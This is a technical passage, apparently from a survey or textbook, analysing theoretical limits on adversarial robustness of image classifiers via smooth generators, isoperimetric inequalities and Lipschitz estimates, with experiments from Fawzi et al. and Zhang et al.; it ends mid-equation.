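The proof uses two inequalities, the isoperimetric inequality and the smoothness condition. Suppose the smoothness condition holds with equality, so that every latent step of length $t$ moves the image by exactly $\omega(t)$. Let the classifier predict one class when the first latent entry $z_1$ is positive and the other when it is negative. Each region is then a half-space, the distance from $z$ to the border is $|z_1|$, and the share of images within $\eta$ of a change in predicted class is exactly $2\big(\Phi(\omega^{-1}(\eta)) - \tfrac12\big)$. No classifier with two equally likely classes can have a smaller share. With three or more classes, the bound still holds but no classifier attains it, because at most two half-spaces fit without overlapping and so the regions cannot all be half-spaces.

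Fawzi and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers should have boundaries close to linear in latent space. The same boundaries can be strongly curved in pixel space because the generator bends them.

They contrast this with a checkerboard, which divides the latent space into unit cubes with alternating labels. The share of points within latent distance $\eta$ of a label change is then at least $1 - (1-\eta)^d$. With $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that is 99%, compared with 4% for the half-space classifier. Both classifiers predict each class half the time, and each could be perfectly accurate if the true labels followed its pattern. A task whose true classes are scattered through latent space in many small pieces therefore limits an accurate classifier's robustness much more tightly than the general theorem suggests.

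### When the distance is small

A perturbation of length $L$ matters only if $L$ is small compared with the length of an image. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pixels so that the average image has the same length as the average latent vector, just under $\sqrt d$. If $L = 1$ on that scale, the distance $2L$ is 20% of an image's length when $d = 100$ and 2% when $d = 10{,}000$. If $L$ is as large as $\sqrt d$, then $2L$ is twice the length of an image, so the theorem rules out nothing of interest.

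The circle from the first section is one of the uninformative cases. Its latent space is one-dimensional, its outputs have length 1, and its Lipschitz constant is $2\pi$. For the classifier that separates left from right, every point on the circle lies within 1.41 of a change in prediction, but the theorem guarantees this for only about 18% of the points.

The latent dimension $d$ limits how much variety a smooth generator can produce. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the root-mean-square distance of generated images from their average is at most $L\sqrt d$, so $L$ can be small compared with the variation among images only if $d$ is large. But a large $d$ does not guarantee a small $L$. Adding a thousand latent entries that the generator ignores would not change the images, $L$ or the bound in pixel units. A flow with 3,072 latent entries may also have a very large Lipschitz constant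 if it stretches some directions strongly.

Expressing the perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm is also partly a convention, because adding the same constant to every pixel of every image changes the norms but not the distances between images.

One version of the result does not require a smooth generator. It defines robustness as the length of the shortest latent step that changes the prediction, so $\omega(t) = t$ works for any generator. With ten equally likely classes, a step of length at most 1 is then enough to change the prediction for at least 89% of latent vectors, though how visible that step is depends on the generator.

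### Extending robustness to arbitrary perturbations

Since $r_{\mathrm{unc}} \le r_{\mathrm{in}}$, any upper limit on in-distribution robustness also limits unconstrained robustness. One might expect a much lower limit for an adversary who can leave the generator's range. Fawzi and colleagues showed that no general theorem can lower it by more than a factor of two, because any classifier $f$ can be turned into one that nearly closes the gap. The new classifier finds the generator's closest output to the input and labels that output instead:

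$$\tilde f(x) = f\big(g(z^*)\big), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|g(z) - x\|.$$

$\tilde f$ and $f$ agree on generated images, so they have the same accuracy and in-distribution robustness there. The claim is that $\tilde f$ satisfies $r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) \ge \tfrac12 r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$.

To prove it, let $x$ be a generated image and $x'$ any input that $\tilde f$ labels differently. Let $g(z^*)$ be the output closest to $x'$. Since $x$ is also an output, $g(z^*)$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is. The triangle inequality then gives

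$$\|g(z^*) - x\| \le \|g(z^*) - x'\| + \|x' - x\| \le 2\|x' - x\|.$$

But $g(z^*)$ is a generated image with a different label from $x$, so it lies at least $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ away. Hence $\|x' - x\| \ge \tfrac12 r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$.

In the circle example, this removes the small defect at $(1.05, 0)$, because the closest point on the circle is $(1, 0)$, which has the correct label. Unconstrained robustness at $(1,0)$ rises from 0.04 to 1, above the guaranteed 0.71. If a flow can generate every image, the closest output to any input is the input itself, so $\tilde f$ is the same as $f$ and is no more robust.

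In practice, $z^*$ is hard to find. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed essentially this method as a defence and tested it on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing. Because the minimisation has many local minima, they ran a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points and kept the best result. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) lists two settings for that search. The faster one takes 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, or 2,000 gradient evaluations per image. The more thorough one takes 20,000 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 400,000 evaluations per image. An ordinary classifier needs a single forward pass.

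Even with the thorough search, an attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes the search finds the exact minimum and preserves only half of the in-distribution robustness, which may already be small. The theorem also does not cover accuracy on real photographs, which the method replaces with the nearest generated image.

### Experiments with GANs

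Fawzi and colleagues calculated the bound for their SVHN and CIFAR-10 GANs, both DCGANs (an early convolutional type) with $d = 100$. They used DeepFool, a gradient-based search, to estimate the distance to the nearest change of prediction for three classifiers per dataset, and compared the bound with these estimates. As in the first section's table, each figure is a 25th percentile divided by the average length of an image, or of a latent vector for steps in latent space.

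The latent bound follows directly from the theorem. For ten equally likely classes, a quarter of latent vectors must lie within 0.158 of a change in the predicted class, which is 1.6% of a typical latent vector's length. The image-space bound also requires $\omega$, which is hard to compute exactly for a trained network. A strict Lipschitz constant would depend on the generator's steepest point in latent space, even if that point were almost never sampled.

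They therefore estimated a version of $\omega$ that only has to hold for most latent vectors. For a given step length $\delta$, they drew 100 latent vectors and ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from each to find the point within $\delta$ whose image was furthest from the starting image. They then took a quantile of the 100 distances and subtracted the share of vectors above that quantile from the guarantee. For example, with ten equal classes and $\delta = 0.5$, the theorem places 63% of latent vectors within $\delta$ of a change in class. To keep a guarantee for 25% of images, one can exclude the 38% of vectors around which the generator is steepest. Any value of $\delta$ gives a valid bound, so one can try several and keep the lowest bound.

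This procedure produced bounds of 0.36 for SVHN and 0.10 for CIFAR-10. For any classifier and a quarter of generated images, some perturbation of at most 36% of the image's length for SVHN, or 10% for CIFAR-10, must change the prediction. These bounds are estimates rather than certified limits because gradient ascent can miss the largest movement, in which case the true bound is higher, and a quantile from 100 samples is uncertain by about five percentage points.

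| Dataset | Classifier | Error rate | Latent | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
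| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the bound was 2.4 to 6.4 times the classifiers' robustness. In image space, it was 11 or 12 times their robustness on SVHN and 12 to 21 times on CIFAR-10. Most of this increase comes from the smoothness estimate, which assumes that the latent step needed to change the prediction is also the step that moves the image furthest. The trained classifiers could evidently be fooled by steps that moved the image three to five times less.

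Unconstrained robustness is even further below the bound than in-distribution robustness. For the standard Wide ResNet it was 500 times smaller than the bound, so the theorem cannot explain why that network was so fragile. On SVHN, the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness was much smaller for ResNet-101 than for LeNet. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to the factor of two in their construction. Their CIFAR-10 results do not follow that pattern, since the ratio was 21 for VGG and 30 for the standard Wide ResNet.

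### Related limits without a generator

Two other papers from 2018 reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the perturbed point is misclassified. They prove that if a classifier has error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, this expression is about 0.1.

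This limit does not apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no errors, but the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does. Very low error is not enough to escape this limit. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet the researchers found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Real data can allow more robustness than spheres do. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average.

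Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that each class has a bounded probability density on the cube of possible images. Let $U$ be the highest density of one class, where a uniform distribution has density 1, and suppose the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the cube. In the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has a different prediction within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ is at least

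$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The result depends heavily on $U$. If a class of CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, its density would be $0.9^{-3072}$, or about $10^{141}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 10, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 extends only to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. Real classes are far more concentrated than this, and if they lie on a thin manifold, $U$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing at any $\epsilon$. A GAN's distribution does lie on such a manifold, but the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues still applies to it because they measure probability in latent space.

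Shafahi and colleagues also show that raising an image's resolution does not by itself fundamentally change the limit on robustness. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels increases the perturbation needed to fool every classifier in proportion to the length of the image. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the norm.

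*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses isoperimetry, applying an inequality for rotations to convolutional networks with random weights. Unlike the generator theorem, which concerns a type of data, this result concerns a type of classifier.

### The dilemma about human vision

A person who sorts images into categories is also a classifier, so the theorem applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can change what people see in most natural images, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space and a small $L$. The results for their own GANs were compatible with people being robust to small perturbations, since a perturbation of 10% or 36% of an image's length is large enough that a person might well change their answer. They expected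 a conflict only if generators with many more latent dimensions remained equally smooth.

Some evidence suggests that human perception is less stable than people assumed. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to perturb images, then showed them for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine categories. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. About 90% of responses no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, participants chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length made with an ordinary network had little effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

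A similar effect occurs at the perturbation size used in benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, which left it 73.7% accurate. They then showed the 2,629 images that fooled it to three members of their team and to GPT-4. The team judged that 727 of these images no longer depicted their original class, because the object had become unrecognisable or the image looked like something else. Assuming people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but the perturbations were designed to fool a network, so ones designed to fool people could lower human accuracy further.

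Nobody can search directly for small perturbations that fool people. As *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out, human responses are noisy, depend on what the person saw before, and provide no gradients. Robust networks are an imperfect substitute. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 17 of them on images designed to make other models disagree. The networks agreed with human participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Failing to find a small perturbation that fools people is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

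These results make the first option more plausible, but "fooled" may be the wrong word for it. If a perturbed picture of a horse now looks like a dog to everyone, we could equally say it has become a picture of a dog. The theorem applies under either description because it is only about whether the prediction changes. Under the second description, it shows that the true categories of a smooth generator with a small $L$ must lie close together, and the changed predictions are not classifier errors.

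Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid choosing a generator by considering all possible $n$-by-$n$ images. They prove that, in every class but one, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of order $\sqrt n$ can change the label of nearly every image, although the length of a typical image grows like $n$. However, nearly all possible images are noise, which a person could put in the one exempt class, "nothing recognisable". The result therefore has little bearing on how stable human vision is for photographs.

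The second option is that the generator's assumptions fail for natural images, most obviously because there are gaps between categories. A generator that jumps across a gap has $\omega(0) > 0$, and the theorem then guarantees nothing for perturbations smaller than the jump. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of conditional generators, which use a different function for each class. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when the data are strongly concentrated in this way, but the proof does not in general provide a method for finding them. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes are consistent with such gaps.

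Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for the relevant concentration in real photographs by scaling the same images to different resolutions. As resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially, contrary to the assumption behind limits such as that of Shafahi and colleagues. This does not rule out a smooth generator, because a GAN's outputs occupy no volume and still satisfy the theorem. Gaps between classes would be stronger evidence against one than small volumes are. Yet the networks in the study became easier to fool as resolution rose, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, considers high-dimensional geometry unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reached the same view from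 experiments on image datasets.

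## In-distribution adversarial risk with a generator for each class

The theorem in the previous section depends on the smoothness of a single generator, which has to produce every class and may stretch the latent space sharply between them. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each class its own generator and derived a limit on robustness from the smoothness of each generator. Their limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, because they counted misclassified inputs rather than the changed predictions that Fawzi and colleagues counted. For the two GANs they tested, trained classifiers were much less robust than the limit allowed.

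### Why separate generators can be smoother

Suppose class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data, and let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of the outputs of its generator $g_i$. The proxy distribution is then a mixture:

$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^K p_i\,\mu_i.$$

To draw a sample, one picks a class with probability $p_i$, draws a Gaussian latent vector $z$ and computes $g_i(z)$. The sample comes with a label, which an unconditional generator does not provide. A conditional GAN is a single network that takes the class as an extra input, and fixing that input to $i$ gives $g_i$.

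A single generator has to cross the gaps between classes, and crossing a gap requires a large Lipschitz constant. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how large for two equally likely Gaussian clusters. If each cluster has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and their centres are a distance $D$ apart, a generator that reproduces both exactly must have

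$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{D^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $D = 6$, $L$ is at least 90. A separate generator for each cluster needs only $L = 1$, because it can shift the latent vector to the cluster's centre. The proof of the lower bound uses the same isoperimetric inequality as the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. Any boundary between two halves of the latent space has substantial probability near it, but the data have almost none between the clusters, so a very small change in the latent vector must move the generator's output across the gap. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) makes the same point about networks that learn actions from demonstrations, and warns that restricting $L$ too tightly makes such a network drop modes.

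Conditioning on the class removes only the need to bridge gaps between classes. If people write the digit 7 both with and without a crossbar, the generator for sevens still has to produce images between the two styles.

### From ordinary errors to adversarial risk

Zhang and colleagues use a local version of the Lipschitz condition. A generator $g$ satisfies it with radius $r$, constant $L(r)$ and failure probability $\delta$ if

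$$\Pr_{z\sim\nu}\big[\,\|g(z')-g(z)\| \le L(r)\,\|z'-z\|_2 \ \text{ for all } z' \text{ within } r \text{ of } z\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The condition applies only to latent steps of length at most $r$, and it may fail around a fraction $\delta$ of latent vectors. A few unusually steep places in the latent space therefore don't determine $L$.

Now write $R_i$ for the classifier's ordinary error rate on class $i$. If every $g_i$ satisfies the condition with constant $L_i$, and $rL_i \ge \epsilon$, then

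$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f) \ge \mathrm{In\text{-}AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f) \ge \sum_{i=1}^K p_i\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(R_i) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_i}\Big) - \delta.$$

The proof of the second inequality starts with the latent vectors that $g_i$ turns into misclassified images, which have Gaussian probability $R_i$. By the isoperimetric inequality, the vectors within distance $\epsilon/L_i$ of them have probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(R_i) + \epsilon/L_i)$. Since $\epsilon/L_i \le r$, the Lipschitz condition ensures that a step of at most this length moves the image by at most $\epsilon$. Subtracting $\delta$ accounts for the latent vectors where the condition fails, and averaging over the classes gives the result.

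For example, let a classifier get 5% of every class wrong, and let $\epsilon/L = 1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.05) = -1.645$, adding 1 gives $-0.645$, and $\Phi(-0.645) = 0.26$. At least 26% of generated images are either misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of a misclassified image from the same class, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 74%. (Zhang and colleagues round this to 75%.)

### The cap on intrinsic robustness

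The bound on risk becomes a cap on intrinsic robustness once one assumes a minimum error rate $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues give two versions, both using the largest of the class constants, $L_{\max}$. The first covers every classifier whose overall error rate is at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^\epsilon_\mu \le 1 + \delta - \min_i\Big\{p_i\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{p_i}\Big) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_{\max}}\Big)\Big\},$$

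provided that $\alpha \le p_i$ for every class. The second covers only classifiers with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ in each class separately:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^\epsilon_\mu \le 1 + \delta - \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_{\max}}\Big).$$

The calculation that gave 74% uses the second version. With ten equally common classes, the first version gives 91.6% for the same error rate and ratio. The results differ because a classifier can reduce its overall adversarial risk by concentrating its errors in one class. If it misclassifies half of one class and nothing else, its overall error rate is still 5%. The region within reach of an error then grows from 50% to at least 84% of that class, which is only 8.4% of all images.

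The table gives the second version of the cap for several error rates, ignoring $\delta$.

| Error rate in each class | $\epsilon/L = 0.2$ | $\epsilon/L = 1$ | $\epsilon/L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.0% | 61.1% | 23.6% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 74.0% | 36.1% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 62.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 86.2% |

As the error rate approaches zero, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ goes to minus infinity and the cap rises to 100% at any ratio. A perfect classifier has no misclassified inputs, so no perturbation of any size can turn an image into one.

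### Estimating the smoothness of two GANs

Calculating a cap requires $L$ for a real generator. Zhang and colleagues used two conditional GANs. They trained the first, an early design called ACGAN, on MNIST to produce 28 × 28 digits from 100 latent numbers and a class label. The second was BigGAN, a much larger model trained on ImageNet photographs, with 120 latent numbers. They chose ten of its classes to correspond to the CIFAR-10 classes and shrank its images from 128 × 128 to 32 × 32.

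For each class, they drew 1,000 latent vectors and, for each vector, 2,000 random neighbours within a radius of 0.5. They divided the distance between the images generated from a vector and its neighbour by the distance between the two latent vectors, and kept the largest ratio for each of the 1,000 vectors. Their estimate of $L$ was the 99.9th percentile of these 1,000 maxima, corresponding to $\delta = 0.001$. Each run required about two million generated images per class, and they averaged the estimates from ten runs.

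Zhang and colleagues report constants from 7.8 to 11.0 for the ten digits, with 3 and 7 the smoothest and 5 the least smooth. The BigGAN constants range from 9.4 for bullfrogs to 14.9 for pickup trucks, and the four vehicle classes have the four highest values. An unconditional GAN trained on MNIST had a constant of 27.01, about 2.5 to 3.5 times those of the separate digits. This agrees with the argument about gaps, but the unconditional GAN and the ACGAN also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

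Zhang and colleagues add that, with $L = 27.01$, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies nothing for perturbations shorter than 3. This is true of the simplified bound, which stays negative until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18. But the full sum over classes gives a stronger bound, which guarantees that about 18% of generated digits lie within $\epsilon$ of a change of prediction when $\epsilon = 3$ and the ten classes are equally likely.

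The smaller constants also have little effect on the cap for MNIST. At an error rate of 1.5% and $\epsilon = 3$, a constant of 27.01 gives a cap of 98.1%, while the ACGAN's largest constant, 11.0, gives 97.2%. The ratio $\epsilon/L$ is small in both cases, so expanding the small error region by that distance adds little to it.

### Why the computed cap is too low

The largest of 2,000 random ratios cannot exceed the true maximum, so the procedure underestimates $L$, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This makes $\epsilon/L$ too large, so the procedure overestimates the region near errors and sets the cap too low. The computed cap is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit, and a classifier could exceed it without contradicting the theorem.

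The error can be substantial in a space of 120 dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For a generator that stretches one latent direction by a factor of 15 and ignores all the others, a typical random step has only about 9% of its length along the steep direction, and the best aligned of 2,000 steps usually has about 32%. The 99.9th percentile of these best values is about 44%, so the procedure would give a constant near 6.6 instead of 15.

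Real GANs are less extreme but still very uneven. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured how quickly the image changes along each latent direction, using a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The rates differed greatly between directions in every GAN they tested. In a 256 × 256 version of BigGAN, 29 of the 128 directions that control variation within a class accounted for 99% of the total squared rate of change. If those 29 directions stretched the image equally, the procedure would give about 72% of the true constant. They stretch it unequally, so the procedure would give less. Random steps all seem to change the image at a similar rate, which Wang and Ponce call an "illusion of isotropy".

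They also found that the steepest directions are similar throughout the latent space, so a search could choose neighbours along them. Fawzi and colleagues also search for steep directions, using gradient ascent, instead of relying on chance to find one.

A comparison with exact values is possible only for small networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) made one for a classifier with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell 1s from 7s. The steepest gradient found at randomly chosen inputs was 42% below the true constant. That method calculates the exact slope at each input, so it can only miss the steepest location. Zhang and colleagues also sampled directions at random, so their estimate could miss the steepest direction too. The 2020 paper also proves that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even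 a rough approximation of the constant for every ReLU network.

A sample of 1,000 latent vectors is barely enough for $\delta = 0.001$, because the largest of 1,000 independent values falls below the true 99.9th percentile 37% of the time.

An overestimate of $L$ would be safe, because the resulting cap is valid but too high. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, developed a method that tracks the possible values in each layer and returns a guaranteed upper bound. For a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, the average bound was about 2.1 million, even within a latent radius of 0.05. They measured image changes in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and latent steps in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. These norms make the number larger than an $\ell_2$ constant, so it can't be compared directly with 14.9. It is also a valid bound on the $\ell_2$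 constant, but it is so large that $\epsilon/L$ is practically zero and the generator's smoothness adds nothing to the cap. Newer sampling methods are more efficient, but *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) still lists scalability as a key limitation of all known methods for verifying properties of neural networks.

### Comparison with robustly trained classifiers

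Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on generated images so that the cap and the scores applied to the same distribution. They generated 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits with the ACGAN. Their BigGAN dataset, which they call ImageNet10, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

They compared three training methods. Adv-Train is standard adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation, and the penalty's weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. LP-Certify trains on a provable bound on the worst-case loss. They used it only for the digits because it did not scale well to ImageNet10. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and on images with $\ell_2$ perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based attack.

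| Generated data | Method | Unperturbed | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LP-Certify | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| MNIST | Adv-Train | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| MNIST | Cap, $\alpha = 1.5\%$ | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adv-Train | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
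| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet10 | Cap, $\alpha = 15\%$ | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

On ImageNet10 at $\epsilon = 2$, neither classifier reached 50%, while the cap was 81.8%. The gap grew with the perturbation size and exceeded 50 points at $\epsilon = 3$.

The paper doesn't specify which version of the cap it used, but one can find out by recomputing an entry. ImageNet10 has ten equally common classes, so $p_i = 0.1$, and the first version requires $\alpha \le 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.15$ that condition fails, since no classifier can get 150% of a class wrong. The second version, with $L_{\max} = 14.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, gives

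$$1.001 - \Phi\big(-1.036 + 2/14.9\big) = 1.001 - \Phi(-0.902) = 0.818,$$

which matches the table. For MNIST the first version's condition holds, but at $\epsilon = 2$ it gives 98.1%, while the second gives the published 97.8%.

The 81.8% cap therefore applies only to classifiers that get at least 15% of every class wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose 15% to reflect the best overall accuracy, and they report no error rates by class. The cap might not apply to a classifier that does well on goldfinches and badly on pickup trucks. For all classifiers with an overall error rate of at least 15%, the optimisation problem in the paper's proof gives a cap of 84.6%. The best case is a classifier that gets one class entirely wrong, half of another wrong, and everything else right.

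The assumed error rate mostly determines the cap. With no smoothness, the formula would give $1 + \delta - \alpha = 85.1\%$, so the estimated constant lowers the cap by only 3.3 points at $\epsilon = 2$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the cap of 83.5% is slightly above the accuracy of TRADES on unperturbed images, so it adds no information about that classifier beyond its error rate.

This also limits the effect of underestimating $L$. If the true constant were three times the estimate, the cap at $\epsilon = 2$ would rise from 81.8% to 84.0%, slightly widening the gap between the cap and the classifiers. No value of $L$ could take the cap above 85.1%. The formula also introduces a small error in the other direction by using the largest constant for every class. With each class's own estimate, the cap would be about 80.9%.

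### Intrinsic robustness and in-distribution robustness

Zhang and colleagues also claim that confining the adversary to the generators' outputs does not change the best achievable robustness. For the set $\mathcal F_\alpha$ of classifiers with an overall error rate of at least $\alpha$, they state that

$$\mathrm{Rob}^\epsilon_\mu(\mathcal F_\alpha) = 1 - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F_\alpha} \mathrm{In\text{-}AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f).$$

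One direction is immediate, since in-distribution adversarial risk never exceeds adversarial risk. For the other, they take any classifier $f$ and define a second classifier, $h_f$, that makes the same errors as $f$ on generated images and gives the true label everywhere else. $f$ and $h_f$ have the same ordinary error rate. An unconstrained adversary gains nothing by using images the generators can't produce, because $h_f$ makes no errors on them. The adversarial risk of $h_f$ should then equal the in-distribution adversarial risk of $f$.

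The analogous construction by Fawzi and colleagues, which labels an input by its nearest generated image, loses a factor of two in distance. $h_f$ avoids this loss because it has access to the true label of every possible input. For the same reason, nobody could build $h_f$, and it is used only in the proof.

The argument has a gap because in-distribution adversarial risk is defined so that the adversary can replace an image of class $i$ only with outputs of $g_i$, while an unconstrained adversary may also use misclassified images from other classes. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and every image has an image of the other class within distance 1. A classifier that gets all of class A wrong and all of class B right has an in-distribution adversarial risk of 50% at $\epsilon = 2$, because the adversary can't replace an image of class B with one of class A. The adversarial risk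 of $h_f$ is 100%.

The proof works if images of different classes are always more than $\epsilon$ apart. Zhang and colleagues assume the classes are separable but do not report how far apart the generated classes are. For real CIFAR-10 images, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance Yang and colleagues found between training images of different classes was 0.212. This guarantees only that the $\ell_2$ distance is at least 0.212, although typical distances are probably much larger.

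When the equality holds, it lets us bound intrinsic robustness from both sides. The in-distribution robustness of any classifier in $\mathcal F_\alpha$ is a lower bound, and the theorem gives the upper bound. Zhang and colleagues searched the latent space for misclassified images and found in-distribution robustness much closer to the upper bound than the scores in the table are. However, a search that misses some errors overestimates this lower bound.

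### Do the inevitability results apply to real images?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier theoretical claims that adversarial examples are inevitable, including those of Fawzi and colleagues, do not apply to real image distributions. Their results do show that this type of argument fails to explain why the classifiers they trained are fragile. At $\epsilon = 2$ on ImageNet10, smoothness accounts for about three points of lost accuracy, while the classifiers lost about 35. An underestimated $L$ can't explain the gap, since with a larger $L$ the theorem would account for even less of the loss.

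However, a high cap does not show that robust classifiers can be trained in practice. It limits the best function in a very large set, which includes functions like $h_f$ that no training method could find. Learning from finite data could impose a much lower limit. Zhang and colleagues are more careful when discussing the table, and say that either better training methods exist or something else limits robust learning. The first explanation is plausible because their adversarially trained networks had only seven layers. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That result is for a different dataset and norm, but it suggests that training accounted for a good part of the gap.

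The results also do not contradict the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes a smooth generator and still allowed considerable robustness on their own GANs. Zhang and colleagues similarly state that robustness becomes unattainable in high dimensions if $L$ stays constant while $\epsilon$ grows. But $L$ may well grow too. When each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, as in the example of Shafahi and colleagues, $L$ grows in proportion to the length of the image, so a perturbation of the same relative size has the same $\epsilon/L$.

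The study's least supported inference is from generated images to real ones. Every constant, cap and accuracy figure in it is for images generated by an ACGAN or BigGAN. If real pickup trucks vary in ways that BigGAN never produces, the constant of 14.9 and the cap derived from it may not hold for real trucks.

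## Searching a generator's outputs for misclassified inputs

One can also estimate in-distribution risk directly by searching the generator's outputs near each test image for one that the classifier gets wrong. Such searches suggest that classifiers still make errors within a generator's range but are much more robust there than outside it. The estimated risk can be too low, because the search may miss misclassified outputs, or too high, because an output it finds may no longer belong to the test image's class.

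### A penalty in place of a projection

For a test image $x$ of class $y$, Zhang and colleagues look for a latent vector that solves

$$\min_z\ \mathrm{Loss}\big(f(g_y(z)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|g_y(z) - x\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

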